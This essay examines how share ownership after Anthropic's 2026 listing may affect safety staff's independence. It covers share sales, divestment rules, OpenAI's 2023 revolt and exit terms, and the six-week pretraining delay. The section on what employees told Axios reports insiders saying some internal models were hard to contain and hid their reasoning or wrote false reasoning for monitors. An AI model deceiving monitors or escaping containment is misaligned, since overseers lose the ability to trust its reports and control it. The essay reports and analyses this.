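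As a partial remedy, US rules let an employee who has no inside information set up a plan that sells a fixed number of shares on fixed dates, whatever the employee learns later. Ordinary staff must wait 30 days between adopting the plan and the first sale, and directors and senior officers must wait at least 90. A tester who set up a plan early would still be exposed to the share price between sales, but would no longer have to choose when to sell.

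### What the founders sold

Each founder sold 3,378,378 shares in the offering at $83. After the banks' fee, each received about $279m before tax, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic七位创始人IPO套现近20亿美元* (2026), a Chinese summary of TechCrunch's reporting.

Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Founders Are Cashing Out While the Stock Tanks*, concedes that nobody can know the founders' motives but thinks the sales look bad. The headline gets the order of events wrong. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed two days before trading began, already gives the number of shares that existing holders would sell, so the founders were not reacting to the fall in the share price. They also did not sell more when demand turned out to be strong. Anthropic enlarged the offering from 825 million shares to 980 million and sold all the additional shares itself.

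Novaknown calculates that the demand raised each founder's proceeds by about $30m, because the shares sold for more than the $70 to $78 at which the banks had first marketed them. One director, Chris Liddell, bought 60,240 shares at the listing price, for about $5m.

After tax at the top rates, a founder would keep around $175m, enough to live on lavishly if Anthropic went bankrupt. In that sense the sale made the founders independent of the company, but it barely reduced their exposure to the share price. Each still held about 237 million shares, and the value of each founder's holding fell by $7bn between the first trade and 24 November, 25 times the value of the shares the founder had sold.

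The founders' next chance to sell comes in about May 2027, when they can sell up to 29% of their shares. The pledge lets them keep only 20%, so a founder who sold the full 29% would have to give away some of the cash.

### Money to leave, and reasons to stay

Money from selling shares can free an employee to object or resign, but few will have made enough from first-day sales to do so. The employee with $10m in vested shares who sold the permitted $1m has perhaps $500,000 to $630,000 after tax, about a year's salary for a senior engineer at Anthropic. After the annual results, the same person could have more than $2m. If money makes people speak up, the effect should begin to show in the spring of 2027.

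Selling doesn't reduce an employee's unvested shares, though, and technology companies commonly give staff new grants every year or so to keep them from leaving. An employee who sells everything they can and then receives another $2m of units vesting over four years again has a stake in the share price and a reason to stay in the job.

A scheduled sale can even strengthen the incentive for a while. Someone who plans to hold shares for ten years may not mind a bad month, but it matters much more to someone about to sell $3.5m of them after the annual results. If a worrying test result became public that week and took 5.5% off the price, the seller would permanently lose about $190,000. OpenAI's staff were in this position when they revolted over Sam Altman's dismissal in November 2023, because the dismissal had put in doubt a planned sale of employee shares at an $86bn valuation. They had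 other reasons, including loyalty to Altman, and nobody has shown how much the sale influenced them.

Shai Bernstein's *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (2015) provides the best evidence on how a listing affects skilled staff. Bernstein compared US companies that filed to list and went through with it against others that filed and then withdrew. Comparing companies before and after listing would mislead, because they choose to list at particular moments in their growth. Companies often withdraw because the stock market falls in the weeks after they file, which has little to do with the quality of their research, so he used those falls to separate the effect of listing from other differences.

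Inventors at the companies that listed were about 18% more likely to leave. The quality of the companies' own patents, judged by how often later patents cited them, fell by about 40% relative to the companies that stayed private. The inventors who stayed did less important work than before. The listed companies also hired new inventors and bought other firms for their technology, which partly replaced the lost talent.

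These results fit the worry that the people a company most needs will leave first, but money may not be the reason. Listing also exposes managers to shareholder pressure, and inventors may leave because the work has become more cautious and commercial. Bernstein found a smaller fall in quality where managers were harder to remove, which suggests that shareholder pressure plays a part. Anthropic's founders are about as hard to remove as any managers in the country. The companies Bernstein studied were also far smaller than Anthropic, and few of them can have made the typical employee a multimillionaire.

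If wealth prompts people to leave Anthropic, those who joined in 2021 and 2022 will probably go first. They have the most vested shares, need a salary least, and are the most likely to have joined for the mission. Their replacements would arrive with large unvested grants and no savings from earlier sales. The staff would therefore become more dependent on Anthropic, and the people freer to criticize it would be those who had sold shares and left.

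There is no sign so far of staff leaving in large numbers. Nolan's *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (2026) describes Anthropic losing allies in the safety movement that helped create it, which is different from losing staff. 财闻, a Chinese financial news service, passes on an unconfirmed report in *Anthropic刚上市就遭 “失血”！Claude Code核心再传跳槽OpenAI* (2026) that Thariq Shihipar, an engineer who had left the team behind Anthropic's programming tool, was joining OpenAI. Someone who moves to Anthropic's closest competitor is presumably not leaving in protest at the AI race.

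Shaya Zarkesh's departure is more relevant. Zarkesh joined in October 2024, worked on training Claude to operate computers, and later led a team that built research infrastructure. The reasons for the resignation became public about three months afterward, in early December 2026, in a long letter to former colleagues. 新智元's *顶尖工程师闪辞，痛批Anthropic又当又立！满嘴AI安全，满脑子却不能输* (2026), a Chinese article on the letter, reports that the main reason was that Zarkesh no longer felt confident that the world is better off because Anthropic exists. Zarkesh still thinks the founders were sincere, but argues that people who are sure they will do more good than their rivals come to see getting ahead as a good deed. It then becomes very hard to get approval for a proposal that might leave Anthropic behind, and easy to justify relaxing a safety standard to keep up.

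Zarkesh, who spent nearly two years inside the company, describes biased judgement but, like Jacob Coxon, blames the race more than the shares. Zarkesh also left before the listing, when more than half of the original grant would have been unvested on a four-year schedule. Coxon gave up all of his Anthropic shares. The people who have objected most publicly did not wait until they could sell, which suggests that the most determined critics don't need the money. Their behaviour is weak evidence about less determined critics, who might be waiting until May.

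### Professions that make people sell

Some professions have binding rules on this. A US criminal statute bars federal officials from taking part in decisions that would directly affect their own finances or those of their spouse or minor children. An official who owns shares in an affected company must stay out of the decision, get a waiver or sell the shares. The rules exempt holdings of up to $15,000 in listed companies. The Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines, also bars many of its staff from owning shares in the companies it regulates, whatever they are working on.

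Auditors face an even stricter rule. Members of an audit team may not own any shares in the company they are auditing, and neither may their close family or anyone above them in the audit firm's chain of command.

By either standard, a safety tester with $10m of Anthropic shares would not be allowed to judge an Anthropic model. Unlike the officials and auditors, though, a tester who had sold every share would still work for Anthropic, with the loyalties that brings.

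Anthropic could still afford a divestment rule for safety staff. Suppose the rule covered 200 people with $10m of equity each, half of it vested. They would sell about 12 million vested shares, less than 2% of the number that traded on the first day. If Anthropic replaced the unvested half with cash over four years, it would pay about $250m a year, or about 3% of its adjusted operating profit annualized from the third quarter. Novaknown reports, however, that without the adjustments Anthropic made an operating loss of $567m in that quarter.

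Staff would bear part of the cost, because selling $5m of shares could mean a tax bill of about $1.8m or more. Federal officials who have to sell can postpone the tax by moving the money into government bonds or diversified funds, but Congress has not given private employees this option. Most would owe the tax eventually, so Anthropic might reasonably lend them the money to pay it or compensate them for paying early.

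Recruitment is the harder problem. Under such a rule, the engineer who joined in March 2025 with a grant worth $561,000 would have received that amount in cash, while a colleague building the models saw the same grant grow to $8.3m. If good researchers expected that to happen again, many would prefer to build models, and the people testing them might be honest and independent but not quite skilled enough. Anthropic could pay testers more in cash, or in units of a broad share fund, but neither would match the chance of a fifteenfold gain. The problem is smaller now because the company is so large that a new grant is unlikely to grow that much.

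Anthropic would also have to decide how far up the company the rule should apply. A tester without shares still reports to managers who own them and who decide whether a result justifies a delay. The auditors' version of the rule includes the chain of command, so it would cover those managers and then Dario Amodei, who would have to part with all of his roughly $19bn in shares. Keeping his 80% pledge would still leave him with nearly $4bn in shares, which the rule would not allow.

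## What the companies did when caution cost money

No leading AI company is known to make its safety staff or their managers sell their shares. The nearest thing to a test is how employees and executives who held shares acted when caution threatened the value of their holdings. There were two such cases at OpenAI in 2023 and 2024, and there have been several at Anthropic in 2026.

### The staff revolt at OpenAI

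On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying only that he had not been consistently candid with the directors. The four directors who voted to dismiss him were chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and three outsiders who owned no shares.

Altman's dismissal put in doubt a staff share sale that the investment firm Thrive Capital had been about to lead. The sale valued OpenAI at $86bn, roughly three times its value early that year. By the end of Monday more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter saying they might leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and brought Altman back. He returned that week, three of the four directors lost their seats, and the share sale went ahead early in 2024.

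Business Insider reported the following month that long-serving employees with the most money at stake had drafted the letter and called colleagues that Sunday night to ask for signatures. Money is a better explanation for the organizers than for the other signers. OpenAI's staff had roughly doubled that year, so if the company applied the two-year holding rule it used in its 2025 sale, most signers could not have sold anything to Thrive. They did have equity that would be worth more if OpenAI survived, but Microsoft had promised to match their pay, so leaving might not have cost them much.

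Employees had other reasons to sign the letter. The board never told them what Altman had done. Many admired him or feared that a company they had spent years building would fall apart over a weekend, and anyone who hesitated could see colleagues' names on the letter. Sutskever himself signed three days after the dismissal and said he regretted his part in it.

It isn't clear that the board dismissed Altman over safety. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI, concluded in March 2024 that the cause was a breakdown of trust, not concern about product safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of the outside directors, later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, among other things. The employees had heard neither account when they signed their letter, and nobody had asked them to choose between money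 and safety, so the letter doesn't show that they preferred money. It does show that directors who own no shares can lose a dispute with employees who own a lot of them, at least if the directors don't explain their reasons.

### Vested equity as the price of silence

OpenAI's exit terms created a much clearer conflict between money and speaking up. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI was asking departing employees to promise never to criticize the company or reveal the promise. Those who refused could lose even their vested equity. OpenAI could also shut former employees out of future share sales, leaving them with equity they could not turn into cash.

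Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, had resigned the month before because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly as it approached human-level AI. He refused to sign, although he expected to lose equity worth about $1.7m, which he put at around 85% of his family's wealth.

OpenAI backed down within a week of the article. Altman said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he was embarrassed and had not known about the clause. Vox then published company documents that contained such a clause and had his signature. OpenAI removed the ban on criticism from its standard exit papers and released most former employees from it. Kokotajlo kept his equity. In June OpenAI also gave former employees the same limits on share sales as current ones. In earlier sales, current staff could sell up to $10m each and former staff only $2m.

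His refusal is very strong evidence of conviction, because he expected it to cost him money. It is impossible to say how many of his colleagues would have done the same, because the people who signed had promised not to talk about it. OpenAI seems to have changed the terms more out of concern for its reputation than out of conviction. It had kept them for years and changed them within days of their becoming public, and the change cost it almost nothing in cash.

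Anthropic had a milder version of the problem. In July 2024 Sam McCandlish acknowledged that some of the company's severance agreements had banned criticism. He said Anthropic was removing such terms and would not enforce them against anyone who raised safety concerns. Those agreements involved severance pay and did not threaten shares that people already owned.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

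Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, sets out which safeguards the company must have before it trains or releases more dangerous models. In the original version, Anthropic promised to stop scaling if the safeguards were not ready, whatever competitors were doing. It dropped this promise in a new version of the policy on 24 February 2026.

Jared Kaplan told Time magazine that Anthropic would not help anyone by stopping training while its competitors pushed ahead. The company's other stated reasons were that tests for dangerous abilities had been harder to interpret than it had hoped, governments had been slow to regulate, and no company could build some of the strongest safeguards alone. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and requires the company to publish regular reports on the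 risks of its models.

The old promise exposed shareholders to the risk of a pause with no fixed end. Kaplan's shares were worth about $6bn at that month's price, and the tender offer for staff opened the same week Anthropic dropped the promise. The timing looks bad but proves little, because a policy like this takes months to rewrite and Anthropic has made Kaplan's argument since it was founded. Still, a promise to pause matters most when keeping it is expensive, and Anthropic withdrew this one before it was tested.

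That same week, the company accepted a cost over a different principle. The US Defense Department had demanded that Anthropic lift its bans on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and for fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused, and the department moved to label it a risk to the military's supply chain, which endangered its sales to defence contractors as well. Within a few days, the same leaders, with the same shares, had given up a safety commitment and kept an ethical one. One difference is that keeping the bans did not slow work on the next model.

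Anthropic's position had hardened by its October share filing, in which Mowshowitz found a refusal to slow down alone. He also thought the filing played down how much Anthropic was willing to pay for safety. Six weeks earlier, Amodei had written in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that Anthropic tried to put "caution over speed and prudence over profit". Neither document is a reliable guide to what the company would do under pressure, because a company about to sell shares has a reason to reassure investors that it won't waste money, and a chief executive addressing the public has a reason to sound careful.

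### What Anthropic held back in the autumn

On 30 November, eleven days after the listing, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). It combined proposals for new laws with a list of steps Anthropic was taking without waiting for them. Press reports often confused these steps with one another. The six-week delay, for instance, applies to pretraining the next model, while the hold on releases applies to models that already exist.

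| Step | What Anthropic gives up | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| Hold on general release of new frontier models until filters against misuse improve | Sales of those models | Sales of current models |
| Limited use of one frontier model inside the company | Some research speed | Testing of that model |
| Delay of at least six weeks in pretraining the next model, from November to January | Time against competitors | Other research, and sales of current models |
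| Wait of 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on better ones | Two weeks of the new model's help each time | The same research with older models |
| Transfer of more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work | Effort on building models | The rest of the model-building teams |

The first two steps, which Johnson quotes in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), have different drawbacks for the company. Holding back a release loses revenue, but the company can still use the model to build the next one. Limiting a model's use inside the company slows research without losing customers. A shareholder who cared mainly about winning the race would much prefer the first. Amodei called both delays costly, but nobody outside Anthropic can estimate the cost without knowing which models they affect and for how long.

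Amodei delayed pretraining to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights (the learned numbers a thief would need to copy it). He wrote that no incident had prompted the delay, and Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, adds that Amodei was prepared to extend it. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

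The earlier arithmetic for a six-month delay implies that a six-week delay would reduce Anthropic's value by about 1.3%, or $16bn at its stock market value just before the announcement. That is about $130,000 for an employee with $10m in shares and $280m for each founder. The loss would be greater if a competitor used the time to win customers, and smaller if the delay held up only part of the business. The latter seems likely, since Rojas notes in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (2026) that the current models stay on sale.

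The benefit may also be small. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Kokotajlo founded after leaving OpenAI, used its model of AI progress to estimate the delay's effect. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks the model slightly understates the effect. Anthropic's researchers keep working during the delay, so the run that starts in January can presumably use what they have learned since November.

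If that is right, delaying the next Claude by six weeks could delay the dangers by only three days, and shareholders would be paying for far more caution than the public received. But the forecast measures only time, and Amodei wanted the six weeks for work on security and alignment. If that work stops someone from stealing the model, it will be worth much more than a three-day delay.

The 14-day wait does better by the same measure, provided Anthropic maintains it as AI takes over more of the research. Lifland estimates that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Both estimates use the AI Futures Project's model, so the second does not independently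 confirm the first.

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, was scornful. He had compared AI development to driving fast through fog near the Grand Canyon, and in September he had taken Amodei to be offering to slow from 90 km/h to 50. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) revised the second figure to 85. He assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude separate today's models from the most dangerous ones, and even then the waits would add up to only 84 days.

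### Why the share price rose

Anthropic's shares opened about 7% higher on the day of the announcement (Nolan, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, 2026). Reuters put them at $98.85 in early trading (cited in Parekh, *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, 2026). They closed at $106.45, up 15.86% and the highest since the listing, according to a Korean news report (정, *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승*, 2026). Each founder's holding gained about $3.5bn.

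The new safety measures may have made Anthropic seem more trustworthy, but its shares could have risen for other reasons, so the rise doesn't establish that investors reward caution. Reuters reported that day that Anthropic had found a weakness in encryption designed to resist quantum computers. Investors could have taken this as a sign that its unreleased models were extraordinarily capable, and bought the shares despite the delay. Other shares rose too. The security companies Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks gained more than 10%, Alphabet 7.4% and the Nasdaq index 1.45%. Some investors were probably also buying because Anthropic's shares had fallen below the listing price the week before.

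The delay was also not entirely news, because an Anthropic spokesperson had mentioned a pretraining delay, apparently the same one, to Axios six days earlier. And the share price was moving for many reasons. The shares were already down 6% before the market opened on the morning after the listing, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026). Nobody could detect a 1.3% loss among movements of that size.

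So the rise doesn't prove that the delay cost nothing, and the people who chose it could not have counted on a rise. They also couldn't have sold in time to avoid a fall, because the founders' shares were locked up for months and most of the staff's until the spring. A bad week in November therefore mattered less to them than the price in May, when a six-week delay would no longer be news.

The date of the decision would be more revealing than the price. In the paragraph announcing the delay, Amodei writes only that Anthropic "recently decided" to require a higher standard. The spokesperson's remark shows that it had decided by 24 November, five days after the listing. Bad news can do much more harm to a company about to sell more than $80bn of shares than to one that has just sold them. A decision made in early November, when it could still have upset the offering, would therefore be better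 evidence of the leaders' conviction than one made on the 20th.

### What employees told Axios

The spokesperson's remark appeared in Mills (2026), *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, which drew on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They told Mills that many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. In tests, these models had been difficult or impossible to contain, and some hid their reasoning or wrote a false version of it for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

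Employees who knew the possible consequences of releasing the models said they feared that executives would choose profit over safety. Several also said that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. These statements do not establish that anyone had chosen profit over safety.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and that the company might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us". The remark about internal models was a response to a proposal, popular with some insiders, that the companies should not release their best models. Doing so would suit an owner who cared more about the AI race than about this year's sales, because the company could still use the models to speed up its own research without outsiders seeing them.

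These employees went further than general warnings about superintelligence, which cost a shareholder little, and described particular models that their employers hoped to sell. If they owned shares, they were speaking against their own financial interest. Anthropic's share price fell below $83 that day, although AI shares had been falling for weeks. But the employees spoke anonymously, and Mills does not break them down by company or seniority. Nobody can tell whether they held $100,000 of equity or $100m, or how many of their colleagues disagreed.

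### Conviction, reputation, regulation or low cost

Amodei's record suggests that his concern about safety is sincere. He was working on AI risk by 2016, long before there was a fortune to be made in it, and he writes that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely. He also says that the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks this is true some of the time. At other times, in his view, Anthropic is unwilling to make the sacrifice, or circumstances leave it no choice in ways that outsiders can't see.

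Of the autumn's steps, moving more than 100 people is perhaps the best evidence of conviction, because a company that wanted only a headline could have got one by doing less. The people moved came from the teams that build the models, and some are senior leaders. They follow dozens who had already moved indefinitely.

Concern for reputation would lead to many of the same decisions. On the day of the listing, more than 100 protesters gathered outside Anthropic's offices, and Jacob Coxon spoke to them. A few days before, a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Amodei writes in the essay that many recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. This may well make competitors behave better, as he suggests, but it also means that a reputation for caution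 helps Anthropic hire, and so has a commercial value that offsets part of the cost.

Parekh recalls in *'All Together Now' in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon's 'Blip 3.0'* (2026) that US officials took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days in June 2026. Anthropic's sales that quarter were roughly $127m a day, so a complete halt for that long would have cost about $2.5bn. The actual loss was presumably smaller because other models stayed on sale. The episode gives Anthropic another good reason to show that it can restrain itself, particularly with a new Congress arriving in January.

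Regulation could also benefit Anthropic by slowing its competitors. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Amodei first called for a slowdown while Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. A limit on the whole industry would tend to keep the leading companies ahead. This explanation fits the call for legislation better than it fits the delay. The delay applied only to Anthropic and followed a quarter in which, according to Mowshowitz, the company had struggled against OpenAI.

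The delay may have cost very little. StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a LessWrong post, reproduces the relevant paragraph. One reader asked whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent the next six weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that faking a pause so publicly would be outrageous and that somebody would expose it. A third noted that OpenAI had also had to slow down that autumn because of safety problems, which would make a pause less commercially dangerous for Anthropic.

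That third reader also defended Anthropic's refusal to stop altogether. He argued that if AI has an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic builds it and a 60% chance when someone else does, Anthropic would make things worse by stopping alone. The conclusion follows from those estimates, but they are judgements that a large shareholding could distort. Someone who put both chances at 70% would have no reason to prefer that Anthropic win.

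### How to tell the explanations apart

METR and the other outside evaluators already have access like that of Anthropic's employees. If they saw the training schedule from before the decision and the records of how the company's computers were used in December, they could say whether it really delayed a training run it was ready to start.

It is harder to tell whether money affects dissent. Comparing how often employees with more and fewer shares object would mislead, because the people with the most shares are also the most likely to have joined for the mission. They might object more than anyone else and still object less than they would have without the shares.

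A sharper comparison is possible because the value of a grant depended so much on when it was made. The price that investors paid rose from $5.61 to $14.10 a share, adjusted for the split, in the funding round of September 2025. Take two engineers who were each promised $500,000 of equity, one just before the price changed and one just after. The first would have received about 89,000 shares, worth $7.4m at the listing, and the second about 35,000, worth $2.9m. They passed the same interviews within weeks of each other, so any consistent difference in how often such people object is more likely to come from the money. (Anthropic would have to confirm how it converted dollars into shares at the time, since companies don't always use the latest funding price.)

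Researchers could begin with *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement that asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. It has 1,386 signatories from the leading companies. If Anthropic hired 200 people in the weeks before the price change and another 200 in the weeks after, and about 30% of them signed, comparing the two groups' signing rates would reliably detect a gap of 13 percentage points but would probably miss a gap of three points.

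But signing is a weak form of dissent. According to the statement, each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and its request would apply to all of them, so a shareholder who signed was risking relatively little. Objections to a particular release would be far more informative. Anthropic could let the evaluators count these by date of hire, without publishing names, and repeat the count after the spring, when most of the staff will be free to sell. If people who had been silent began to object once they had sold, that would suggest their shares had kept them quiet.

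The pretraining delay comes up for review in January. If the security work is finished by then, starting on schedule won't show whether the company is sincere, because a cynical company would do the same. The decision will reveal more if the work is unfinished, a competitor has just released a better model, and the annual results that will let staff sell another 35% of their shares are only weeks away.
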